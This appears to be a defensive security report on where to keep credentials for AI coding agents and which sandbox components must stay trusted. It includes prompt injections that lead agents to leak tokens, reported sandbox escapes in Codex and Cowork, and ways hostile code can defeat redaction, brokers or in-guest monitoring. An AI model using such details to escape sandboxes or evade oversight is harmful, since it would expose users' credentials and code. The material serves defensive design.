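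Despite these sensible precautions, a flaw in how Codex handled one piece of input could have exposed the token, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes. A commentary by Canyon Road places the flaw in the set-up phase, when the container had both network access and its secrets. The precautions depended on only trusted commands running before the token was removed. Masking the log hid the token from people reading it, but not from code running in the container.

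### What prompt-level measures protect

Developers have several ways to keep a secret out of the text that the model reads or writes. These are useful, but none of them changes the install script's access to a token that is still in the sandbox.

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal keys. This can keep a cooperative model from pasting a token into an answer, a commit message or a bug report. It works only if the model recognises the token and follows the instruction, and a prompt injection may cause it to ignore the instruction. Jin and colleagues add that a model can disclose a credential by transforming it or placing it in the parameters of a tool call. A filter that looks for the original string in the model's answers would miss both.

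The larger problem is that the install script reads the token from a file and opens its own connection, without involving the model. Tool calls may bypass the model too. *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes flaws in the three companies' agent software, since patched, that let some forged calls run without involving the model, so instructions in the prompt had no effect on those calls.

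Redaction is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Software searches text for strings that look like keys and replaces them before storing the text or sending it on. If this happens before the harness sends the prompt, the model provider doesn't receive the token. Redacting before logging also keeps the token from the people and programs that read the logs, which is useful because a log may be available to many employees for years after a 30-minute session. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes tool outputs and logging among the ways agents leak sensitive data.

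Redaction changes only the copy of a token that passes through the redacting software. Git needs the original, so it stays where git can read it, and the install script can read it there too. Data that the script sends over its own connection never passes through the harness's redaction. Redaction can also miss a token in text that does pass through, because a search for the token's usual form may not recognise one that a program has encoded or split across two lines.

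Another approach is to have the model write only the secret's name in its call, say `REPO_TOKEN`, and have the harness replace it with the real value when it executes the call. This keeps the token out of the prompt, the saved conversation and the provider's systems, as long as the command's output doesn't repeat it. This may be enough for a team that mainly worries about leaks through the provider or its own transcripts.

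Keeping secrets out of the prompt does not protect them from the install script if the harness sends the completed command into the sandbox. Suppose the model asks to push the branch with `REPO_TOKEN`. The harness, running outside the sandbox, inserts the token and passes the command in. When git runs, the token is in its memory, and perhaps in its environment or command-line arguments. A program that the install script left running at minute 5 can look for it there. Substituting the token inside the sandbox is weaker still, because the token has to be stored there before the model asks for anything.

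Ubl and Arora give a case where withholding the secret works well: an agent can query a database through a tool without ever seeing the database password. Whether this is secure depends on where the tool runs. If it runs in the sandbox, generated code may be able to read the password from the tool's configuration or memory. If it runs outside, the code can send queries through the tool but cannot copy the password. The password therefore has to be both stored and used outside the sandbox.

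The next suggestion is often a vault, a server that stores secrets and releases them to programs that can prove their identity. A program that fetches its token from a vault at run time doesn't need the token stored in the repository or the sandbox's image, where it might remain for months. This protects against a leaked image or an old backup. The company can also change the token in one place, and the vault can record each request.

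When the token is used, though, it is in the sandbox again. The program that fetched it has it in memory and may write it to a file or pass it to git as a variable. The sandbox must also prove its identity to the vault. If that proof is a key in a file or a role on the machine, the install script can use it to request the token, along with any other secret that the same identity may fetch. A vault login with broad access can therefore be more valuable to the script's author than the single token it replaced. The metadata service is similar, since it also releases credentials at run time to any code on the right machine.

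Vaults can still reduce the damage by issuing short-lived tokens. If a token expires an hour after the session begins, an attacker who receives it at minute 5 has at most 55 minutes to use it, compared with months for a typical long-lived token. This helps against an attacker who collects tokens and sorts through them later, but much less against a program that uses each token as soon as it arrives, because copying a private repository may take only seconds.

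### Encryption at rest and deletion after start-up

Encryption at rest means storing data so that it is unreadable without a key. It protects a token on a stolen disk or in a leaked backup. Jin and colleagues regard it as a baseline but not as sufficient for agents, because an agent has to use its secrets often and they are most exposed during use.

Encryption protects the token from the install script only if the script can't decrypt it. Ordinary disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the operating system decrypts each file for any program with permission to open it, so the script can read the token as easily as git can. Encrypting the credential file separately helps little if the key is in another file or variable in the same sandbox. Hiding the key may slow the script down, but if another program in the sandbox can decrypt the file without a person's help, the script can too, because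 it has access to everything that program uses.

Encryption does protect secrets that the session never needs. Some teams keep the production database's password encrypted in the repository and give the decryption key only to the production servers. The script in the dependency upgrade can copy the encrypted file, but it can't read the password unless the key is also in the sandbox or an unencrypted version remains in the repository's history.

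Deleting an environment variable from one process after start-up does not remove it from programs that started earlier and received their own copies. The process's starting environment may also remain readable after the deletion. A shell start-up file like the one in Maiti's audit would set the variables again each time a new shell opens, so a clean-up program could report success and the next command would still receive all 12 keys.

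Deletion works if the company removes every copy of the repository token before minute 5, because the install script then finds no repository token. The company needs the token at minute 0 to clone the repository, and again near the end to push the branch. The safest approach is to use a separate token for the clone and revoke it at GitHub afterwards, since revocation makes any forgotten copy useless. Putting a new token in the same sandbox at minute 28 would expose it to whatever the install script has left running or altered, so the company would have to push from somewhere else.

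The registry token is harder to keep from install scripts because npm normally downloads the private packages and runs the scripts in the same step. The company can instead download all the packages with scripts turned off, remove the token, and only then let the approved script run. This takes more work to configure, and it fails if npm's configuration file or another process still has a copy of the token. Even when it works, the script can still read the private packages that the token protected.

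The protection in Jin and colleagues' system depends on what the attacker can do. The system keeps secrets in a separate program, a broker, which carries out the agent's requests so that the agent never holds the secrets. The threat model relies on the operating system to separate the two programs, and explicitly excludes an attacker who has root on the same machine and reads the broker's memory. This is reasonable if the broker and the hostile code run in different places. But if a team installed the broker inside the sandbox, the excluded attack would become possible, because an install script that became root there could read the secrets from the broker's memory.

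## Which components must stay trusted when the agent fails?

As the broker example shows, whether a component is safe to rely on depends on the rest of the design. It is more useful to ask which guarantee the design would lose if the attacker controlled that component.

Which components must stay trusted depends on the guarantee. For example, a harness outside the sandbox must keep the model's commands inside the sandbox, but nobody relies on the harness to detect a forged test result.

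### The test applied to the dependency upgrade

Suppose the company runs the upgrade in a microVM and keeps four components outside it: the harness, the credential broker, the egress proxy and the control plane. The egress proxy decides which connections may leave, and the control plane creates and configures each sandbox.

| Component | Guarantee that depends on it | What happens if it obeys the attacker |
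| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervisor and host kernel (for a container, the host kernel alone) | Code in the sandbox cannot control the host or other sandboxes | The script's author takes over the host, every sandbox on it, and any proxy or broker running there |
| Harness | The model's commands run only in the sandbox | Commands run on the harness's own machine, and the author gets the model API key |
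| Egress proxy | The sandbox contacts only allowed destinations | The script can send the private source code anywhere |
| Credential broker | Code in the sandbox cannot copy a token or use it for other requests | The author gets the repository and registry tokens |
| Secret store | Only the broker can fetch the session's tokens | The author gets those tokens and perhaps every other secret in the store |
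| Policy | The proxy and broker enforce the rules that the company intended | Both work correctly but permit the author's server or an unwanted push |
| Control plane | Each sandbox gets only its own settings and access | The sandbox gets another session's access, or keeps running after minute 30 |
| Image builder | The sandbox starts without hostile code | Hostile code is present from minute 0 in every session that uses the image |
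| Log store | The company can find out what happened | The record omits the theft, so nobody revokes the tokens |
| Human approver | Exceptions go only to requests that the company would accept | The author gets whatever the approver has the power to grant |
| GitHub, which enforces the token's scope | The repository token works only for the permitted repository and actions | A token meant for one repository opens others |

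These guarantees can fail together. If the proxy and broker are ordinary processes on the host, code that takes over the host can read the broker's memory and rewrite the proxy's rules. Ghosh (2026) accepts this risk in *Tracekit Box*, an open-source system that runs each agent job in its own microVM. Its first version keeps the proxy, the secrets and the program that signs the session's record on one host. Moving the broker to another machine would stop an attacker on the host from copying tokens, but the attacker could still send requests through the broker while the session lasted.

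The company also needs to know who can change the policy, because the proxy will enforce even a bad rule. Tracekit Box can read its settings, including the allowlist, from a file in the repository that the agent is editing. An agent that could rewrite this file could choose which destinations are allowed in the next session. Tracekit Box therefore does not copy changes to that file back to the developer's repository unless the operator explicitly permits changes to sensitive files.

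The image, the file system that a sandbox starts from, needs similar care. *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a gap in Anthropic's Cowork. Several versions of the desktop app checked only that the image file existed and carried a version marker. A program already running under the user's account could therefore alter the image, and later sessions would use the altered version. Tracekit Box checks the guest kernel and the copy of Firecracker that it downloads against cryptographic fingerprints built into its own program. Users therefore don't have to trust the download server, but they still have to trust whoever publishes Tracekit Box.

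How much a human approver can give away depends on the design. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, counts the operator as part of the trusted base whenever the operator approves a request. But in Zhang's system, which controls what long-running agents may do, approval is only one of several conditions:

```
admit a request = the agent's process is active
                  AND it holds a capability for this operation
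                  AND the request is within the task's limits
                  AND (policy allows it OR a person approves it)
                  AND it is within budget
                  AND it goes through a known, checked operation
```

A capability here is a recorded permission for specific operations on a specific resource. If the agent holds a capability for only one repository, a tired operator can't give it access to a second, but can still approve a harmful push to the first.

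The channel that carries the approval must also stay trusted. In Tracekit Box, a person approves a connection by running a command on the host. Nothing in the microVM can run that command, but any host process under the same user account can. Ghosh warns that a program directing several agents could approve its own connections if it can run commands under that account, and advises operators to give that program a separate account.

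The company relies on GitHub for a check that it can't inspect. A broker that forwards only requests for one repository would add a second check that the company controls.

A component that stops working poses a different risk from one the attacker controls. If the signing program in Tracekit Box stops responding, the host refuses every later command and connection, so an attacker who can crash the program may interrupt the upgrade but gains no access. If Ghosh had chosen to let unsigned connections through when the program was down, a crash would have removed the check.

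### What the design should be able to lose

The attacker can compromise the model, its output, the workspace, the guest's kernel and the agent software in the guest, so the guarantees about tokens and destinations shouldn't depend on any of them.

The model can call tools outside the sandbox, so the limits on those tools must hold no matter what it requests. The model's output deserves no more trust after another agent has summarised it. Anthropic warns about systems in which a main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than raw tool results because the report came from "us". The sub-agent may have read hostile instructions in those results and passed them on.

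The correctness of the branch is harder to protect, because the model writes the code and the install script can alter it. The company has to trust both unless it adds an outside check, such as a reviewer who reads the changes and a fresh test run elsewhere.

The workspace, the folder of files that the agent works on, can carry an attack out of the sandbox. Docker lists files that run as a side effect of ordinary development, including build scripts, editor tasks and Git hooks (programs that Git starts at certain moments). If the sandbox edits the developer's own folder, changes to these files reach the host immediately, and `git diff` doesn't show changes to Git hooks.

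Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, the program read a cloned repository's settings, which could start commands, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads them only after the user has answered.

Ghosh's example workflow for GitHub handles an untrusted workspace by splitting the work into three jobs. In the first, the agent works in the microVM while the model key is available. The second runs the resulting code with no secrets. The third holds the token for writing to the repository but runs no code from the repository. In the dependency upgrade, a hostile test could still report success in the second job, but it would find no token there.

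An attacker who controls the guest's kernel also controls the file permissions, system-call filters and monitoring that depend on it. Ghosh decided against monitoring inside the guest because hostile code running as root could kill the monitor or feed it false information. Tracekit Box treats even its own first program to start in the guest as hostile, so the host limits the size of that program's messages, parses them strictly and checks every file path in them.

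This choice has drawbacks. Tracekit Box records only what crosses the boundary, so a script that runs a hundred commands inside the microVM appears as one command plus any connections and file changes that result. The host's trusted code for reading messages from the guest also becomes a target. Ghosh tested it by fuzzing, or feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs, and found nine flaws, six of them in the egress proxy. All nine have since been fixed. The most serious could have broken two guarantees by sending a real credential to another site while the signed record named only the permitted one.

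### Where published threat models draw the line

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox for agents on a developer's own computer. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) surveys the ways attackers can reach agents. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the programming language Scala to limit what an agent's code can do.

| Threat model | Trusted | Not trusted |
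| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghosh | The host, including its proxy and image builder; a separate signer | Everything in the guest, including Tracekit Box's own program there |
| Wang and Zheng | The host's kernel, the sandbox's supervisor process and the agent runtime that starts it | Code in the sandbox and the data it reads |
| Dehghantanha | Model weights and system prompt; the software that runs tools; secret storage; the company's document index | User input, outside content, tool output, and the model's output until something validates it |
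| Odersky and colleagues | The Scala compiler, a library that controls access, the runtime and an optional local model | The cloud model, the agent, all code it submits and outside content |
| Zhang | The host's operating system, the agent runtime, its database and administrators, and the operator when approving | Model output, repository files, tool results and tools that the agent generates |

Ghosh trusts nothing in the guest, so the guarantees of Tracekit Box are meant to hold even when hostile code has root there. Each connection is allowed or denied on the host before it opens, as is each changed file before it reaches the developer's repository. The guarantees don't cover data sent to an allowed destination.

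Tracekit Box uses a separate signer to make its record believable, but in all the published runs the signer ran under the same host account as the main program. The agent couldn't forge a record, but any other process under that account could. All 13 end-to-end checks passed on real hardware, but they were scripted attacks, and nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent told to escape. The first version also lacks Firecracker's jailer, an extra layer that restricts the microVM program on the host.

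Wang and Zheng put flaws in the host's kernel out of scope, so Sandlock offers no guarantee against an attacker who can exploit one. In return, it starts in about 6 milliseconds in their comparison, versus 100 for Firecracker and 300 for Docker. The difference adds up when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute.

They also trust the agent runtime, which is roughly what this report calls the harness. The runtime tracks what the agent is doing, so it can change the limits during a task, for example by cutting off the network once installation ends and the tests begin. If it fails to do so, the kernel still enforces the fixed rules for that command, but a runtime controlled by the attacker could start the next command with looser rules. In the dependency upgrade, cutting off the network after installation would be too late anyway, because the install script runs while npm still needs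 the network.

Dehghantanha's list of trusted components includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). This appears to contradict the survey's description of the model as an "untrusted code generator" and its guidance that operators should assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

Most of the contradiction disappears once we specify which guarantee the components must protect. The guarantee that the agent normally does what users ask depends on the model's weights, because an attacker who altered them could make the agent misbehave on certain tasks. Keeping the registry token from the attacker shouldn't depend on the weights, since the design already assumes that the model may obey the attacker. But Dehghantanha defines one trusted base for the whole system's security and doesn't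 separate these guarantees. A team that relied on the list might count the system prompt as protection for its tokens, even though the install script never has to read the prompt.

Odersky and colleagues trust the model the least, and assume that a cloud model may help the attacker. In their system, TACIT, the agent submits Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. To affect anything outside itself, a program needs a capability, which is a value such as a file handle. Before a program runs, the compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use and rejects code that breaks the rules.

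Classified data arrives in a wrapper. The agent's code can process it only with a function that holds no capabilities, written `T -> U` in Scala, and the result is also wrapped. Such a function can't write to a file or open a connection. A hostile model could therefore run code that compares two secret contracts, and could make the comparison misleading, but it couldn't send their text to the network or read it into its own conversation.

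TACIT's guarantee depends on more than the compiler. A local model that summarises classified text must not keep it for later queries, and the type system can't check whether it does. Programmers can also mark library code as safe when the compiler can't verify it, and that code must then be trusted too. In the dependency upgrade, the compiler would check the Scala program that starts npm but not the JavaScript in the package, so TACIT would still need a sandbox to contain the install script.

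Zhang states a similar limit for Agent libOS, which controls the requests that pass through its runtime. When the runtime refuses a request, hostile code may still have another way to cause the same effect.

### Claude Cowork moves its agent loop

Cowork shows how changing a product's layout can change which components must be trusted. In its original design, the agent loop and the code it ran shared a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine was meant to have access only to the folder the user selected and a settings folder, while login credentials stayed in the computer's keychain. If the loop followed an attacker's instructions, it could damage the selected folder and misuse connected services, but it had no authority to run commands outside the virtual machine.

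Any failure while the machine was starting also made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop to the host, where it could still respond and help fix the problem. Anthropic moved local MCP servers, the programs that connect the agent to other tools, because they were hard to audit inside the machine, they broke when it was updated, and some needed access to programs on the host.

The company has since moved most sessions to its own servers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes both current arrangements:

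| | Original local design | Local sessions now | Cloud sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent loop | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer | In a cloud sandbox |
| Code that the agent runs | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | In the same cloud sandbox |
| Access to the user's files | Through a shared folder | Directly, under a permission system in the app | Through the desktop app, which checks permissions |
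| Local MCP servers | In the virtual machine where possible | On the user's computer | Not in the sandbox |

The first move changed little for hostile code. Shell commands and generated programs still run in the virtual machine, behind the hypervisor and the machine's network filter. If the machine is unavailable, these commands fail with an error, and Cowork doesn't run them on the host.

The move matters more when an attacker influences the model. File access and web fetches now happen on the host, where a permission system in the application enforces the folder and network limits. If an attacker controlled that system, they could remove the limit on which files the agent can read without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. Anthropic's view that the move made little difference to security is right for code in the virtual machine but less clearly right for these tools. Anthropic's own experience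 supports caution, since standard isolation software held up while components the company had built itself had flaws.

The local MCP servers also now run outside the machine's protection, so a malicious server would have the host's permissions whatever the sandbox did. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software that a user chooses to install, and lets administrators disable them. Docker's sandboxes have the same arrangement, and Docker tells users to treat local MCP servers as trusted parts of the host.

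By Anthropic's count, two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an attacker gained root in the guest, because they operate outside the guest's kernel. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic deliberately kept them small. Anthropic also runs a filter inside the machine that checks the session token on requests to its own API, but an attacker with root could presumably disable that too.

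In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that the folder limit had also failed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, code with root in the guest could reach files across the Mac, including SSH keys, because the host had shared far more of its file system than the selected folder. One of the researchers said in TechRadar's *It’s not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that no permission prompt appeared. The folder limit therefore depended on trusting the guest's kernel, although the design was supposed to work without that trust. Sharing only the selected folder with the virtual machine would have kept the limit outside the guest's control.

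Administrators probably can't count on returning to the original layout, because Anthropic's *Configuration changelog* lists the setting "Require full VM sandbox" as deprecated. Anthropic provides the detailed threat model for the desktop version on request.

Cloud sessions again put the agent loop and the code it runs in one sandbox, so hostile code may be able to take over the loop. It would find session tokens that expire within hours, but not the tokens for connected services, which stay outside the sandbox. It also could not change the proxy that limits its connections. If it requested the user's local files, the desktop app would have to enforce the folder limit. Anthropic's servers process any local file that the agent opens, so keeping those files confidential now also depends on Anthropic's infrastructure.

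The agent loop's location therefore matters less than whether any component can let commands run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's outside process can do this, so if an attacker controlled it, any command could run with the developer's permissions. The local version of Cowork has no component that can do this for shell commands, even though its loop runs on the host.

Some work needs exceptions, and a design can limit the access they grant. In Tracekit Box, an approver can allow a connection to a destination that isn't on the allowlist, either once or for the rest of the session. The proxy still refuses private addresses and the cloud metadata service, even if the approver allows them. If the package in the dependency upgrade needed a file from an unlisted site, such an exception would let the install script contact that site, whereas exempting the script from the sandbox would give it access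 to everything the developer's account can reach.

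## Where should credentials be kept?

During the dependency upgrade, git and npm have to authenticate to GitHub and the package registry on the company's behalf. The five main ways to arrange this differ in what the install script can copy, what it can do without copying anything, and how long that access lasts.

| Where the credential is | What hostile code can copy | What it can use | For how long |
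| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A long-lived key in the sandbox | The key | Everything the key permits, from any machine | Until the key expires or someone revokes it |
| A short-lived, narrow token in the sandbox | The token | The few things the token permits, from any machine | Until the token expires, usually within hours |
| In a credential broker outside, with a placeholder in the sandbox | The placeholder, which is worthless | Any request that the broker accepts | Until the session ends |
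| In a tool outside that performs the whole operation | Nothing | The operations that the tool offers | Until the session ends |
| In a device or program that signs requests but never releases the key | Signatures, but not the key | Whatever a signature authorises | Until the session ends, or longer if a signature or a connection outlasts it |

The last three arrangements work only if the broker, tool or signing device runs where the script can't take it over.

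### Keys and tokens inside the sandbox

Storing a long-lived key in a file is the easiest option to set up, because git and npm look for one there. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists incidents that show the risk. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. A worm called Shai-Hulud stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to publish itself in packages that its victims maintained. This worked because the publishing tokens were long-lived and could be used from any machine. These incidents involved developers' own computers, but malicious code in a sandbox can read a token in `.npmrc` just as easily.

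The company could instead have GitHub issue a token that lasts an hour and covers one repository. Ellipsis' *Cloud Agents*, the documentation for a hosted coding agent, gives an example of a narrow token, which lets a documentation agent read the repository with the API code but write only to the one with the documentation.

GitHub enforces the limits on a narrowly scoped token however the agent behaves. Anthropic still considers such tokens insufficient, because relying on them assumes that a model can't do much with limited access, and models keep improving. The argument is strongest for credentials that can start further work. In Anthropic's earlier single-container design, for example, an attacker with stolen tokens could have opened new, unrestricted agent sessions. The worst case for a one-repository token, that someone copies or changes the code, is easier to predict.

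Short-lived tokens give little protection against a program that uses them as soon as it steals them, and attackers have automated how they handle stolen credentials. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google found a server where an automated system managed more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services. The article also reports that NIST, the US standards agency, advises that agents' credentials be valid only for as long as necessary and restricted to the intended recipient. A one-hour bearer token meets the first condition but is not restricted to the intended recipient.

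### How a broker injects a credential

A credential broker lets programs in the sandbox work with a placeholder. In Ghosh's Tracekit Box, the placeholder for a GitHub token is `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits. A request to GitHub's API goes through these steps:

1. A program in the microVM puts the placeholder in the request's `Authorization` header, the field where many services expect a key, and sends the request to the broker.
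2. The broker checks that the destination is one the operator has bound to this token. Ghosh requires exact host names, such as `api.github.com`, and doesn't allow wildcards.
3. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token in that header. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in the request, the broker blocks it.
4. The broker forwards the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection.
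5. When the response arrives, the broker overwrites any copy of the token in it and passes the rest to the program.

Without the destination check, the install script could send the placeholder to its author's server, and the broker would deliver the real token there. The broker replaces placeholders in only one header because services store and display much of what they receive. If it also replaced them in the body of a request, the real token could end up in a public comment. The last step is needed because some services repeat part of a request in their reply, for example in an error message.

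Tracekit Box searches each response for the token itself and for four common encodings of it, including hexadecimal and base64. It requests uncompressed responses from the bound hosts and rejects partial ones, because it can't reliably search compressed or incomplete text. The search would still miss a token that a service returned encrypted or reversed, so it is safer to bind a token only to hosts that have no reason to repeat it.

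The real token could also enter the microVM by accident, for example in a forgotten configuration file. Before starting, Tracekit Box rejects any workspace file, environment value or command line that contains the token.

Two of Ghosh's 13 end-to-end checks test this mechanism. In one, a test server received the real value while the microVM held only the placeholder. In the other, the broker refused a request that carried the placeholder in a different header. A recorded demonstration used a real GitHub token successfully. Each end-to-end check covers one case, and Ghosh relies on unit tests and fuzzing for the many ways to encode a secret. Ghosh hasn't measured how much the broker slows requests down.

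Several companies now sell sandboxes that keep real credentials outside the sandbox. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes hold a placeholder in an environment variable, and a network proxy replaces it with the real credential in requests to approved hosts. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes the equivalent for Google's Gemini API. GitHub's command-line program checks for a token before doing anything, so the agent sets the token to "dummy" and the proxy puts the real one in the request header.

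Docker's proxy writes the header itself, which helps with git. Over HTTPS, git usually combines the user name and token and encodes them in base64, so a broker that searched the header for a placeholder would have to decode it first.

Some products also offer looser rules. Docker's *Credentials* describes custom secrets, whose placeholder the proxy replaces anywhere in the traffic to one domain. This works for services that expect a key in the request body, but if the service also stores text that other people can read, hostile code could use the setting to publish the key. Anthropic has an "unrestricted" setting that replaces the placeholder in requests to any host the sandbox may contact. In the dependency upgrade, the script could then have the GitHub token sent to the package registry. Listing the permitted hosts for each credential takes little work and prevents this.

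### Why HTTPS requires the broker to decrypt

HTTPS encrypts everything between a program and the server, including the headers. An ordinary proxy can read the host name but not the encrypted data it passes on, so it can't find a placeholder or add a token.

The broker therefore has to be the endpoint of git's encrypted connection. It presents git with its own certificate for GitHub, decrypts the request, inserts the token, and forwards the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection. Git accepts the broker's certificate only if the sandbox trusts the certificate authority that signed it, so the operator installs that authority's certificate in the sandbox and keeps the authority's private key outside.

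This gives the broker more power than its job requires. It can read the company's source code as git pushes it, and git can no longer check GitHub's certificate, so the broker must. Ghosh limits the risk by creating a separate certificate authority for each microVM. That authority can issue valid certificates only for hosts with a bound credential, and by default the broker leaves HTTPS connections to other hosts encrypted. Programs that accept only one specific certificate will reject the broker's and fail.

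Traffic also has to reach the broker. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, git, npm and pip follow the usual proxy settings, but some programs don't. Node.js's `fetch()` function, for instance, ignores them by default. The operator can redirect such traffic at the network level. Otherwise, if the sandbox has no other route out, these programs fail, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose anything.

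The broker doesn't have to decrypt anything if the operator can change the address a program contacts. The program sends an unencrypted request to the broker over a local channel, and the broker adds the key and makes the HTTPS connection. Claude Code supports this for its requests to the model, and Maiti's design for the healthcare fleet also uses it. In that design, each agent's container sends its requests to a neighbouring container, which holds the keys and limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. This protects the keys only if the boundary between the two containers holds.

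### Request signing, databases and SSH

Replacing a placeholder works only when a service expects to receive the secret itself. Amazon's cloud API instead checks a signature that the client computes over each request with its secret key. A program that has only a placeholder would compute the wrong signature, and the broker couldn't fix it by replacing a string. The broker would have to hold the key, discard the signature and sign the final request itself, which requires code for Amazon's signing scheme. Many teams will find it easier to put temporary credentials for a very narrow role in the sandbox and accept that hostile code can copy them.

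Databases usually have their own protocols. With PostgreSQL's default login method, the client proves that it knows the password without sending it, so the traffic contains no password to replace. A broker therefore has to log in itself and then relay the sandbox's queries. The script can still run any query that the account permits, so the company should give the account as few permissions as possible.

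In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the chief executive of Kernel, which runs browsers for agents, says its agent connects directly to the company's databases using environment variables stored in a vault. She doesn't name the protocol. If the service only replaces placeholders, the databases presumably accept a key over HTTP.

SSH has its own encryption, and the client logs in by signing data tied to that one connection. Docker forwards SSH signing from the host, which lets programs in the sandbox log in to any reachable server that accepts the key. For git, the simplest solution is HTTPS, which an ordinary broker can handle. Tracekit Box's first version doesn't support SSH.

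### Tools that perform the whole operation

A broker that injects tokens still lets hostile code write the request. A tool outside the sandbox can instead accept only a description of the operation and perform the operation itself. CapSeal, a system by Jin and colleagues, does this for HTTP and SSH.

Before using a secret, the agent has to request a capability for a specific purpose. An HTTP capability might permit only POST requests to one path on `api.example.com`, with a body that matches a declared format. The paper's SSH example allows only one user on one server, a fixed command prefix, at most three arguments, and at most 2,048 bytes of output. CapSeal also compares the server's key with one recorded in advance, so it won't run the command on an impostor server.

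Each capability works only in the session and on the local channel that CapSeal issued it for. Every use needs a new sequence number and a one-time value, so hostile code can't record a valid request and repeat it later.

In the dependency upgrade, such a tool might offer only one operation, pushing one named branch to one repository. The script could still corrupt the code on that branch, but it couldn't read the company's other repositories or delete branches. The tool must not run git hooks or follow git settings from the sandbox's copy of the repository, because the script could have changed them and they would then run where the token is kept.

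A tool also avoids intercepting encrypted connections, since it contacts the service directly. But somebody has to write and maintain a tool for each operation, whereas a broker works with git and npm as they are.

Jin and colleagues built a working prototype of CapSeal and compared it with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. When prompts asked for an HTTP key, the other two systems revealed it in every trial and CapSeal never did, as expected, because an agent using CapSeal never has the key. No system revealed an SSH key, so that test showed no difference between them.

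The test of unauthorised use matters more for this design, but it doesn't distinguish between the systems either. Prompts asked the agent to use a credential on the wrong host or for a forbidden command, and no system did so, including the two without CapSeal's restrictions. The case for restricted operations therefore depends on how they work, not on this experiment. The experiment does show that they can run with little added delay. With local servers and an SSH connection already open, CapSeal added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

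### Keys that sign but cannot be copied

Ganesan objects that brokers still hold bearer tokens, so anyone who breaks into a broker can copy them. His alternative is modeled on passkeys, which replace people's passwords with keys stored in secure hardware. A program called the authenticator runs separately from the agent, keeps a different key for each service in a security chip, and signs on the agent's behalf. An intruder who took over the authenticator could request signatures while controlling it but couldn't copy the keys.

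The harness fills in the address in each signature from the live connection, so a deceived model can't get a signature for GitHub and use it on another site. After login, the service issues a short-lived access token under DPoP. This standard requires a fresh signature from the key each time the client uses the token, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key.

The install script could still request a signature from the authenticator. Ganesan's design rejects requests from processes that the authenticator didn't launch, directly or indirectly. But in the dependency upgrade, the agent starts npm, which starts the script, so the script would apparently pass this check. Two other limits would matter more. A person signs a mandate listing the services and actions the agent may use, and high-risk actions such as publishing a package need fresh approval each time.

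Ganesan hasn't built the system, and services would have to accept its signatures. For services that don't, the design uses a broker instead. Today this placement is most practical for SSH, which already uses signatures.

### What Managed Agents leaves in the sandbox

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, keeps the OAuth tokens for outside tools in a vault. When the model calls one of these tools, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault, and makes the call. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential.

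Anthropic's original article alone doesn't establish whether other code in the sandbox can read a repository token. The service uses the token to clone the repository while it sets up the sandbox, and wires it into "the local git remote". The agent can then push and pull without handling the token. A common way to set this up is to write the token into the repository address in git's settings, where the install script could read it. But the article also says that the redesign made tokens unreachable from the sandbox, which would rule out this method.

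Later sources indicate that code in the sandbox can't read GitHub tokens. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that repository tokens are kept in the vault, and that a proxy fetches and decrypts them only on demand. The most explicit source, *Managed Agents*, appears to be a third party's copy of Anthropic's developer documentation. It says that the token never enters the container, and that git's requests go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox. The git remote would then presumably point to the proxy and contain no token.

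None of this independently confirms that code in the sandbox can't reach any credentials. The outside review by hi120ki, *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, reaches the same conclusion, but it repeats Anthropic's description. According to the field list in Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, which explains how customers attach a repository, API responses never include the token. This protects the token from people who query the API, but not from code in the container. A customer who needs certainty could check git's settings in their own session.

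Even if the install script can't read the token, it could still run `git push`. If the agent doesn't need to push, customers can prevent this by supplying a read-only token.

### How long a stolen credential remains useful

The difference between copying a credential and using it through a broker can be expressed as an exposure time. With all times counted from the start of the session, and "min" meaning the earliest of the times listed:

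```
Copied credential:    exposure = min(expiry, revocation) − theft
Brokered credential:  exposure = min(session end, expiry, revocation) − theft
                      requests ≤ rate limit × exposure
```

Suppose the install script gains access at minute 5 of the 30-minute upgrade, and the company discovers the theft on day 21 and immediately revokes any stolen credentials that still work. The broker accepts at most 10 requests a minute.

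| Credential | Stops working | Exposure | Where the attacker can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90-day key in the sandbox | Day 21, when the company revokes it | Almost 21 days | Anywhere |
| One-hour token issued at minute 0 | Minute 60, when it expires | 55 minutes | Anywhere |
| Credential in a broker | Minute 30, when the session ends | 25 minutes | Only through the broker, for at most 250 requests |

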